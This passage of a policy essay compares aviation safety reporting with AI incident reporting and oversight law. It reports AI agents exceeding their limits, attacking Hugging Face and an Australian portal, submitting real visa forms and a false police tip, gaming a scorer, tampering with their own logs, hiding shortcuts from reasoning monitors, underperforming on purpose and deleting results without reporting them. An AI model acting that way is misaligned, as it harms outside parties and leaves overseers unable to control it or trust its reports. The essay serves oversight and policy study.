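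Even with these limits, the outside review corrected OpenAI's first announcement, which said the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. The investigators found that the agents could already produce the flags, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to trick the automatic scorer in case it rejected flags they had not earned properly. OpenAI's August account also says that most of the agents already had the flags, and adds that its own version of the scorer never checked how the flags were earned. The agents gained no points from the attack.

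About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and some 700 joined the attack. OpenAI identified four patterns that contributed to it:

- Agents sought credit for tasks by means that OpenAI had not intended.
- They rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of those they discussed.
- They communicated without permission.
- They adopted goals from one another. One agent recognised that the attack was unauthorised and paused, then continued when another agent posted "GO".

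Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

The transcripts contained much of the agents' reasoning, whereas a cockpit recorder captures what pilots say but not what they think. But that reasoning may not reveal the real cause of the agents' behaviour. The agents had also tampered with the logs of their own actions to fool the scorer, so investigators could not trust every record.

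OpenAI published a 37-page account on 26 August, the same day as the outside review. Forlini points out that the account omits the exact instructions given to the agents. Without them, readers can't judge how clearly OpenAI had told the agents what was off limits. Hugging Face's report, published a month earlier, contains more technical evidence.

OpenAI has since required chain-of-thought monitoring in tests of its most capable models. If responders cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI also promises a more centralised response to incidents. These changes are sensible, but no outside body has the job of checking that they happen. In aviation, the NTSB does this by tracking its recommendations.

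### Anthropic's intrusions, the visa forms and the police tip

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error left the models connected to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic assessed the incidents itself and published the assessment in September as *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

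Anthropic faulted both the set-up, which had misinformed the models about where they were, and the models' behaviour. It judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. A safety board might similarly name both a controller's wrong clearance and a pilot's failure to question it. But a safety board would have no stake in the finding, whereas Anthropic built the models, ran the tests and holds the records.

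Two other cases involved no hacking. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and disclosed it publicly in October. The August applications suggest that either nobody had noticed the ones in May or the response to them had failed.

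In July, another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the department in early October. The police criticised the delay.

OpenAI was even slower to notify the government in Australia. In June, its agents breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the government's social services agency. According to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI learned of the breach in August. Australia's prime minister said the company did not notify him until 10 September, when it sent its findings to a general government inbox.

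| Event | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the affected organisation knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face | 10–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, through its own monitoring |
| Breach of the Australian portal | June | August | 10 September |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Early October |
| Visa applications | May and August | By October | By October |

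European aviation staff must report listed events within 72 hours. A similar deadline would have got the notice to Australia weeks sooner, but it would have helped much less in the Philadelphia case, where most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the incident. A pilot who descends to the wrong altitude usually finds out within minutes, but an AI company may run thousands of agents without anyone watching most of them. Reporting rules for AI therefore also depend on how well companies monitor their own tests.

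### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
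- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

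*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara of the AI policy research organisation GovAI, reports that California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold. The law's wording suggests why. Nobody was hurt, and the breach came nowhere near the scale of a catastrophe, so only the fourth category could plausibly apply. The agents evaded OpenAI's controls and falsified records, but officials would also have had to find that this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An aviation rule written this way would cover crashes but exclude most near misses.

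The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and possible remedies, to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights;
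- serious harm to property or the environment.

A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines for a first report. The deadlines range from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 days for less urgent harms, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, according to GovAI. But EU rules do not require an independent investigation, or require developers to routinely share what they learn with competitors. The AI Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. It is therefore debatable whether the rules cover incidents during internal tests, especially when the main model involved was never meant for release, as at OpenAI.

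### Control incidents and near misses

In October 2026, the US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary guidance for companies that train and test AI agents. US government documents now use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, including today's systems. The guidance defines a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits, controls or security measures their operator has imposed. These limits can be explicit or implicit, and the event counts even if it affects no one outside the company.

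A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". If an agent tries to submit a visa form to the real government website and a network filter blocks it, that would probably be a near miss. If the form goes through, the event is a control incident even if an official immediately deletes the form. Neither event would normally have to be reported in California or the EU.

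The guidance excludes actions that an attacker directed, such as when an agent obeys an instruction that a criminal hid on a web page. The definition covers unauthorised payments, messages and movements of physical machinery as well as hacking, so it would cover both the false police tip and the Hugging Face breach. The word "significant" still leaves companies a good deal of discretion.

The ten voluntary practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. They include giving agents clear limits, running drills, and setting up a way for outsiders to report incidents to the company. The guidance also recommends partnering with independent auditors. According to Hoefer, it calls for tamper-resistant logs, root-cause analysis and stronger controls before tests resume, and creates channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the three agencies. If OpenAI had followed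 these practices in May, somebody would probably have logged and escalated the message board as a control incident weeks before the breach.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force set up that month, also told developers to report any incident with their models at once and to repair the damage promptly, according to Hoefer. At its first formal meeting, the task force assigned Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to design a way for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. Michael's department buys AI systems and has military interests in them, so companies may be less frank with it than pilots are with NASA.

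### Databases and sharing between companies

Public databases of AI incidents mostly collect cases that are already public. The AI Incident Database, which the Partnership on AI established, has gathered more than 2,000 reports of harm, many from the press. It focuses on tangible harm from AI systems in use and does not track near misses. It includes examples of AI misidentifying suspects, but a case in which an agent nearly escaped a laboratory test would not appear unless the company published it.

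In March 2024, Dixon and Frase found in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* that the United States had no concerted effort to monitor and document AI incidents. Researchers and officials have also lacked a common definition of an incident, and Wei and Heim found no consensus as of July 2025. Their own working definition covers both events that caused harm and events that could have. The October guidance partly settles the definition for agents, but only in the United States and only for failures of control.

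The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which large companies' agents did things their users had not wanted, escaped from tests or made up results. This list is closer to what a safety board would want. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically, and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. These researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, which would be much broader access than OpenAI allowed in August. The 44 cases can't show how common such behaviour is, for the same reason that ASRS reports can't measure how often pilots make mistakes.

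Developers can also warn one another. Companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats such as unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, but it is unclear how the companies use it. United's 1974 warning might have reached TWA through a private channel like this, but outsiders would not have been able to see whether anybody had acted on it.

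NIST is still working out how these arrangements fit together. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a May workshop, distinguishes continuously exchanging safety information from formally notifying a designated authority. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibilities among its areas for future work.

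### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's brief addresses US states and the EU. Several of its recommendations would bring AI rules closer to aviation's, and most of them correspond to something that went wrong in 2026.

1. **Make near misses reportable.** OpenAI would then have had a duty to report at least some of what its staff saw before July.
2. **Include incidents during training, testing and internal use.** Agents started the Hugging Face message board during training, and the breach happened during a test.
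3. **Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.** METR and Redwood could investigate only because OpenAI invited them.
4. **Require more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions.** Hugging Face announced that AI agents had attacked it four days before OpenAI traced them to its own tests.
5. **Specify what data developers must preserve.** An investigation months later is of little use if the company has deleted the transcripts.
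6. **Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reporting.** A safe harbour would limit the legal consequences for a company that reports promptly.
7. **Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.**

The seventh matters most for avoiding what happened in hospitals, which collected millions of reports and investigated few. The first would need the most careful drafting. If companies had to report every time an agent tried to open a blocked website, officials might receive thousands of reports a day and miss the few that mattered. A severity threshold would help, and so would the kind of judgement Macrae saw in airline investigators.

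### Proposals for an AI safety board

In September 2026, Senator Ed Markey introduced the proposal closest to an NTSB for AI. As Johnson describes it, the president would nominate the five members of the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations, and the Senate would have to approve them. Each would serve for five years, and neither party could hold more than three of the seats. The board could subpoena witnesses, employ its own engineers and forensic experts, and examine hacks that were "narrowly averted". It would work separately from enforcement and would not assign legal fault.

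This would correct the main weaknesses of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had no subpoena power and whose members were all dismissed in a day by a new administration. But Markey's board would concentrate on hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure. The visa applications and the police tip were not hacks. Hugging Face is a private company that might not count as critical infrastructure, though the board could perhaps have investigated that case under its power to examine weaknesses in the AI supply chain. A broader remit, based on the October definition of a control incident, would avoid these gaps.

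According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, lawmakers from both parties introduced another bill in November to create such a board. They also proposed safeguards for the federal government's own AI agents. Two other bills deal with reporting rather than investigation. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would improve how the government tracks AI security and safety incidents. The AI Incident Reporting Act would let a company file a first report quickly and add details later. Rep. Moran's office says the bill protects sensitive information but lets agencies share reports with intelligence services and law enforcement where appropriate. By contrast, pilots who report honest mistakes to ASRS know that NASA will not give those reports to prosecutors.

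The breaches have made these ideas more popular in Congress. Twenty-six House members, seven of them Republicans, founded an AI safety caucus on 19 November and cited the OpenAI and Anthropic cases (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). House Democrats have signalled that they will investigate AI companies and push for new rules, while Republicans complain that the government isn't enforcing existing laws (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). Congressional hearings could bring out new facts, but they are a poor substitute for a safety board because politicians look for someone to blame.

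### Lawsuits, secrecy and victims

Hoefer sees a problem that aviation also had to solve. A candid report may describe exactly what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. Other developers need those details to avoid repeating the failure, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could use them to prove negligence. If companies expect this, their lawyers will make the reports vaguer.

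The usual remedy is to separate reporting from liability. Suppose an AI agent deletes a small clinic's patient records, and the developer's report admits that an engineer had noticed similar behaviour six weeks earlier. A law could keep the report out of court but let the clinic sue and prove the same facts with other evidence. US law treats crash reports in much the same way. The developer could then report honestly and still be held responsible for the damage.

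But this would be harder for the clinic than for a crash victim's family. Outside experts can examine wreckage, but the developer may hold nearly all the records of what its agent did. Any protection for reports should come with a duty to preserve those records and a way for victims to get them. Otherwise a safe harbour could protect companies in ways that harm victims.

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the October guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The guidance includes a practice on coordinating with affected parties, but the practice is voluntary, so it gives victims no right to be notified promptly. Aviation's confidential reports rarely raise this problem, because most concern events that harmed nobody. But an AI agent may have copied a third party's private data in an event that its developer regards as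 a near miss.

Markey objects that companies already keep too much secret and that the public has learned critical details "piecemeal" from companies with little incentive to disclose their failures. A confidential scheme could make that worse if it replaced public reports. In aviation, confidential reports exist alongside public accident reports. Some details, such as an unfixed software flaw, may still have to stay private for a time.

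### The dismissals at OpenAI

Staff may know about a problem that their company has not reported. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI says an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was part of his job.

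Both accounts could be partly true. A company that lets outside evaluators see its secrets needs rules about who tells them what, and an employee can break those rules while trying to improve safety. But the company can also enforce those rules more strictly against people whose disclosures embarrass it. The public evidence doesn't show which happened here.

An airline's Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) committee includes the regulator and usually a union, and a pilot can also report to NASA. OpenAI, by contrast, set its own confidentiality rules, investigated the alleged breach and decided the penalty. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against safety staff for disclosing what they reasonably believe is a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. But it protects only disclosures to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain colleagues,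 not to private evaluators such as METR.

The dismissals may deter reporting even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that the company's communications about the case had discouraged open disagreement about safety. AI researchers could decide that saying nothing to an outside evaluator is safer, much as American Airlines pilots left the ASAP reporting program when they stopped trusting their managers. A channel like ASRS, run by a body with no power over companies or their staff, would let researchers report concerns without having to judge which disclosures their employer will tolerate.

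### Aviation's features compared with AI's rules

The table compares US aviation with current arrangements for AI. It leaves out the White House process that Michael is designing and the bills in Congress.

| Feature | US aviation | OpenAI's review of the July breach | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code | US guidance of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | The NTSB is separate from the regulator | Partial: outside researchers, within limits that OpenAI set | No independent investigator | The AI Office receives reports and also supervises developers | Recommends outside auditors |
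| Access to evidence | The NTSB controls the wreckage and can compel evidence | About 1,300 transcripts and six days on the premises | No special powers for investigators | The Commission can demand documents and evaluate models | Companies should keep and analyse evidence |
| Near misses | ASRS collects them | Earlier warning signs mostly outside the outside researchers' scope | Mostly not covered | No general duty to report them | Defined, with voluntary reporting |
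| Immunity | Limited, for people who report in time | None | None for companies; some protection for whistleblowers | No safe harbour for companies that report | None |
| Publication | Public accident reports and de-identified incident reports | Two public reports | Anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 | No general duty to publish | Encouraged |
| Follow-up | The NTSB tracks responses to its recommendations | OpenAI checks its own fixes | No duty to carry out fixes | Developers report possible remedies | Companies should strengthen controls before resuming |

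## Which of the conditions that let aviation learn does advanced AI share?

Airlines could learn from failure partly because they make millions of similar flights in aircraft that change slowly, and because nobody overlooks a crash. AI developers run their models even more often and can keep better records of each run. But they replace their models every few months, many failures look like successes, and researchers cannot yet fully explain why a model did what its logs record.

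### Why flying was easier to make safe

The sociologist Charles Perrow is best known for arguing that some accidents are unavoidable. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he traces them to unlucky interactions between many parts, as the essay *Perrow's 'System Accidents'* explains. They are more likely when a system has interactive complexity, where parts affect one another in ways that are hard to follow. Tight coupling, where trouble in one part quickly spreads to others, also makes them more likely.

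Flying has a good deal of both, but Perrow thought it also had unusual advantages. There are so many flights that problems soon show up, crashes are conspicuous, and the passengers include politicians and executives who can insist on improvements. Perrow also valued incident reporting, which he said often gives designers "counterintuitive findings about system flaws" (quoted in LSE's *Why flying is safer than ever and what we can learn from it*, 2018).

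Downer (2024), in *Rational Accidents*, starts from the problem that it is impractical to prove a new airliner safe by test flights alone. To be 95 per cent confident that the airliner will have a fatal accident no more than once in 5.6 million flights, the recent world average, a manufacturer would need about 16.8 million test flights without a fatal accident. All the world's airlines together take about five months to make that many flights. Engineers use calculations and laboratory tests instead, but these depend on assumptions that may be wrong in ways nobody can detect beforehand.

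Airliners became extremely reliable anyway. Downer attributes this largely to long service with slowly changing designs. Airlines flew similar aircraft for decades, accidents revealed the mistaken assumptions, and manufacturers carried the corrections into the next model. Few other technologies can repeat this, so Downer thinks aviation's practices transfer much less well than people believe.

*Anatomy of a disaster* (Downer, 2010) examines one such mistaken assumption. In 1988 a large section of the roof tore off Aloha Airlines flight 243, a 19-year-old Boeing 737, and a flight attendant died. Engineers had good reasons to think that a crack in the fuselage would let the air out harmlessly before it grew dangerously long. They had not understood how the many tiny cracks in an old aircraft could join up. Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one caused by a reasonable belief that turns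 out to be false. Nobody can foresee such an accident, but engineers can learn from it about every aircraft of the same design. New designs are more prone to such accidents because they depend on more untested beliefs.

| Condition | Airliners | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Many comparable trials | Tens of millions of similar flights a year | Huge numbers of runs, on very different tasks |
| Stable designs | Types that stay in service for decades | New models every few months |
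| Visible failures | Crashes become public at once | Many failures resemble good work |
| Influential victims | Politicians and executives fly | Varies widely with the type of harm |
| Rivals that share | Airlines pool flight data | Companies choose what to publish |
| Recoverable evidence | Wreckage and recorders, if found | Potentially complete logs and repeatable runs, but no full account of causes |

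### Many trials of different things

A developer could run an AI agent 16.8 million times far sooner than a manufacturer could make as many test flights. But those runs would show only that the agent was safe at the tasks it did in them. A flight from Lisbon to São Paulo is much like one from Paris to New York, whereas an agent may book a hotel in one run and manage a hospital's network in the next. A million successful bookings are very little evidence that it will manage the network safely.

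An aircraft also flies the same way whether it carries passengers or test engineers, but an AI model may behave differently in a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Auditors found signs inside the model that it had classified some situations as tests, although it had not written this anywhere. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its test results will make it look safer than it is.

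Separate runs may not be independent either. When some 700 OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, they had been reading each other's messages and adopting each other's goals. Counting them as either 700 failures or one would be misleading. Perrow's concept of interactive complexity describes this case better than a comparison with 700 separate flights.

### Designs that change every few months

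The NTSB took eight years to explain why United flight 585 crashed. The answer still mattered in 1999 because airlines worldwide were flying 737s with the same kind of rudder valve. An eight-year investigation of an AI model would probably finish long after the developer had retired the model.

New models can also change in ways that undermine the methods people use to check them. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that worked well on an older model might therefore miss more in a newer one. An airline would have a similar problem if the voice recorders in its new aircraft picked up less of what the pilots said.

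Developers do, however, reuse training methods, test environments, access controls and monitoring software from one model to the next. If agents escape from a test through a shared software store, agents running on a very different model could later escape the same way. Investigators will probably find their most lasting lessons in these reused methods and systems. The same is often true in aviation, where careless chart checking or the workload in a control tower can remain a problem after a particular aircraft is retired.

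Once a remedy exists, it can be deployed much faster in AI than in aviation. After the FAA ordered a redesigned rudder for the 737, airlines needed years to fit it to their fleets. A company that hosts its own model can replace it for every user within a day, but if it has published the model's weights, it can't replace the copies other people have.

Changing an AI model is riskier than changing a valve on an aircraft. Engineers can test a new valve on its own and know that it will not affect the radio. Retraining a model to stop one behaviour can unintentionally change others, and every copy of the retrained model will have any fault this introduces.

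### Failures that look like successes

A model can take a shortcut and still produce an answer that looks correct. *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases in which its models had hidden mistakes or made up data. If an agent invents one figure in a 40-page market analysis, the client may never find out. The closest equivalent in aviation is an error that goes unnoticed on a flight that lands safely, and investigators learn least about these errors.

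Aircraft designers sometimes accept clumsier equipment to make errors easier to see. The two control columns of a Boeing 737 move together, so each pilot can see and feel what the other is doing. Ben Berman, the former NTSB official who became an airline captain, gives this example in the LSE article. The written reasoning of AI models is a partial equivalent, as long as it reflects what the models are doing.

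Even when an AI failure becomes public, outsiders seldom learn much about how it happened. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which its founder modelled on aviation's databases. The news stories in the database rarely contain enough technical detail to help another developer avoid the same mistake. The database's editors tried to fill the gap by collecting official responses from the companies involved, but only 48 of the 962 incidents had one.

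One AI failure was investigated the way plane crashes are. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian for the first time, public investigators published detailed reports because it was a transport accident. Carl Macrae, who had earlier studied airline safety teams, used these and other accounts to identify 24 sources of risk, from the technology to the culture of the organisation. This suggests that AI failures can be as instructive as plane crashes when somebody with access investigates them.

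Perrow's point about influential passengers applies unevenly to AI. Richards and colleagues found tentative evidence that organisations harmed by AI get more substantial responses than individual users do. They also found the greatest demand for new laws in cases with no known developer. Most of these involved deepfakes, which can impersonate celebrities and politicians. A person whose benefit claim an algorithm wrongly rejects has much less influence than they do. The study's data come from the press and probably overstate how much attention the average victim gets.

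### Why a rival might share

AI developers have more to lose by sharing information about failures than airlines, which do not compete on safety. A useful account of why a model cheated may have to describe how the company trained it, which competitors want to know for reasons other than safety.

AI companies still publish some of what they learn. Anthropic released the code for the tool that detected signs that a model knew it was being tested, along with trained versions for popular open models. Google published an embarrassing result from one of its training runs, and OpenAI described a way to make models admit their mistakes. Any AI developer can read these, whereas TWA never saw United's 1974 warning. But each company decides what to publish, so outsiders can't tell which failures it has left out.

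### What logs and replays can establish

Good records are AI's greatest potential advantage over aviation. The flight recorder on USAir 427 captured too little to settle what the pilot had done with the rudder pedals, and investigators argued about it for years. A developer can store every instruction an AI agent received, every command it issued and all the reasoning it wrote.

AI investigators can also rerun the event and could measure how much each factor contributed, whereas crash investigators usually have to identify contributing factors from indirect evidence. Suppose an agent deleted a customer's database after another agent told it that the customer had approved the deletion. Investigators could restart the agent from just before it read the message, 1,000 times with the message and 1,000 times without it. If the agent deleted the database in 300 of the runs with the message and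 20 of the runs without it, the message made the deletion 15 times as likely.

They can do this only if the company has kept the model and a faithful copy of its surroundings. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood had no way to question the main model in the Hugging Face case, and that OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. The outside investigators also found that agents had altered parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they checked, as if a flight crew had edited its cockpit recording. The alterations were small, but the investigators could not rule out having missed more skilful ones.

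A successful replay could show that the message triggered the deletion, but not why training had produced an agent that would delete a database based solely on another agent's message. To test an explanation, a developer might have to retrain the model with part of the original training left out, which could be very expensive.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its activations, the numbers it computes internally. For years Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to break models down into understandable parts and explain how these produce behaviour together. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team had changed its priorities, partly because a full account had proved difficult. It now focuses on work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year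 earlier, which it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

Recent failures are one reason for Anthropic's change. Lindsey describes a growing need for forensic investigation and root-cause analysis, because models have attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The team has helped investigate several of these cases. It often wants to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which its written reasoning may not show.

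One of the more promising interpretability tools translates a model's activations into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two copies of a model together. One copy describes the activations in writing, and the other tries to reconstruct them from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original. A description that leaves out something important should lead to a worse reconstruction.

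But the training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true or readable explanations. The two copies could in principle settle on wording that allows accurate reconstruction but misleads a human reader, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. In one experiment, AI agents with the tool were better than those without it at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Anthropic already bases some of the monitors it uses on tools like this, although Lindsey says they aren't reliable enough to be the main defence.

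Simpler tools can recognise a particular behaviour. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developer did not intend. The researchers built probes that detect this signal while the model is working. The probes can warn that a model is cheating, but they do not explain what caused it to cheat.

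Interpretability methods have also produced convincing explanations that turned out to mean nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time detected brain activity related to the people's emotions. Several popular interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random settings, which have learned nothing. The paper recommends testing each explanation against specific alternatives and stating how uncertain it is.

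Like the NTSB in the USAir 427 case, AI investigators could choose the explanation that best fits the evidence. Their evidence would include transcripts, replays and findings from inside the model. They could conclude that a message or a badly designed test made an accident more likely without having a complete theory of neural networks, but they would need something much closer to a complete theory to promise that the remedy had removed the cause.

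### When Google penalised the reasoning

Aviation gets much of its information from people who report their own mistakes. AI models can also describe what they did, and two results suggest that what happens to them after they do so matters a great deal, as it does for pilots.

During one small Google training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The run did not produce any model that Google released. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, present this as an example of why Google does not normally penalise models' written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and Cheng (2026) quotes them in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

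| Measure | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Terms related to shortcuts in the reasoning (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions (start = 100) | 100 | 126 |
| Share of shortcuts that the model did not mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |

Open discussion of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61 per cent, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was getting much better. The solutions showed that it had got worse. A fall in ASRS reports is just as ambiguous, but Google could tell whether the problem had improved because it also had the solutions.

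In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, though it comes from one small experiment. At the end, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning was still worth reading, but it had become a much worse guide to how often the model cheated.

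### Training a model to confess

OpenAI tried the opposite approach in *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), rewarding a model for admitting what it had done. After the model answers a user, it receives a separate instruction to write a confession. It must list every instruction it should have followed, including implicit ones, assess whether it followed each, and note anything it was unsure about. A second model then scores the confession for honesty and completeness.

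The score for the confession does not affect the score for the answer. If the model cheats on a programming test and admits it, it keeps whatever reward it got for the answer and earns another for the admission. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to an "anonymous tip line" on which the model can turn itself in, though they acknowledge that a real informant would not usually keep the proceeds.

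Barak and colleagues argue that even if a model can fool the grader of its answers, confessing honestly should usually be easier than fooling the grader of its confessions. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50 per cent chance of tricking the grader, so training favours the trick. When the model then has to confess, a lie might also work half the time, but the model can instead point to the line of code it used to cheat. If the grader accepts that evidence more than half the time, training will favour honest confession.

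OpenAI tested this by using a weak grader to score both the model's answers and its confessions. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The grader was bad at counting, so the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the grader increasingly accepted these false labels. Yet the confessions became more accurate, until the model reported nearly every failure.

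In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4 per cent of all cases, including those in which it followed its instructions. If it broke them half the time, for example, it would have failed to confess about one violation in eleven. Most of the unconfessed violations came from genuine confusion, when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake. Pilots can't report mistakes they haven't noticed either. The crew of TWA 514 believed they were following their chart when they flew into the mountain.

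The confessions were weaker on motives. In one test, researchers told the model that they would not release it if it scored above 50 per cent. After further training, the model was less likely to confess fully to failing on purpose. In most of the borderline cases, it admitted to giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below the limit, which an investigator would want to know. Because the confessions follow a set format, a model may also answer honestly about the rules it lists but never mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about. Its ordinary reasoning is more likely to reveal such problems.

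OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept and used relatively little computing power for training. The argument that telling the truth is easier than lying also depends on the model lying badly. If a future model could accurately predict which false statements its grader would accept, "I followed every instruction" might be easier to write than a detailed admission, and just as hard to disprove.

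### Where the comparison with pilots breaks down

Just culture is only an analogy for the two experiments, even though punishing candour led to silence at Google and granting immunity led to confessions at OpenAI. A pilot who hides a mistake weighs the risk to their licence. Google's model may have weighed nothing, because training made some kinds of text less likely. Immunity encourages pilots to reveal what they already know but doesn't otherwise change them, whereas training changes the model that does the reporting.

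This makes a fall in confessions harder to interpret. Suppose a developer uses confessions to find out which tasks its model cheats on, then trains the model to stop cheating. If the model confesses less afterwards, it may be cheating less, or the training may have made it less likely to confess when it cheats. Some airline pilots regarded extra simulator sessions as a punishment and stopped reporting. Training could reduce a model's confessions as a side effect, even if the model doesn't regard it as a punishment.

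Pilots can also choose to send their reports to NASA, which has no power over them. A model's confessions go to the developer that trains it, and the developer decides whether anybody else sees them. This resembles an airline's internal reporting scheme, but with no regulator or union on the committee that reviews reports.

A model's reports can also depend on who is likely to read them. In *GPT-5.6 won't be Oppenheimer*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) gave models the role of a research agent that had made a discovery with dangerous uses, and told them that their reports often leaked to the military. GPT-5.6 left the discovery out of 93 per cent of its reports, and in 57 per cent of the trials it also deleted the result. Three newer models, including OpenAI's Astra, rarely deleted anything and always reported it when they did. An investigator could not rely on a model that destroys evidence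 without saying so, even if some people would approve of GPT-5.6's caution.

ASRS has never had a figure for the share of mistakes that pilots report, but AI developers can measure the equivalent for a model. They can set up situations in which the model is likely to break a rule, check independently whether it did, and count how often it reports the violation. An outside body could run the same test with cases the developer has not seen. The result would apply only to that version of the model and to the kinds of misbehaviour the testers had thought of, so they would have to repeat the test after each round of training.

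## Does aviation's record answer the claim that institutions will fail on AI?

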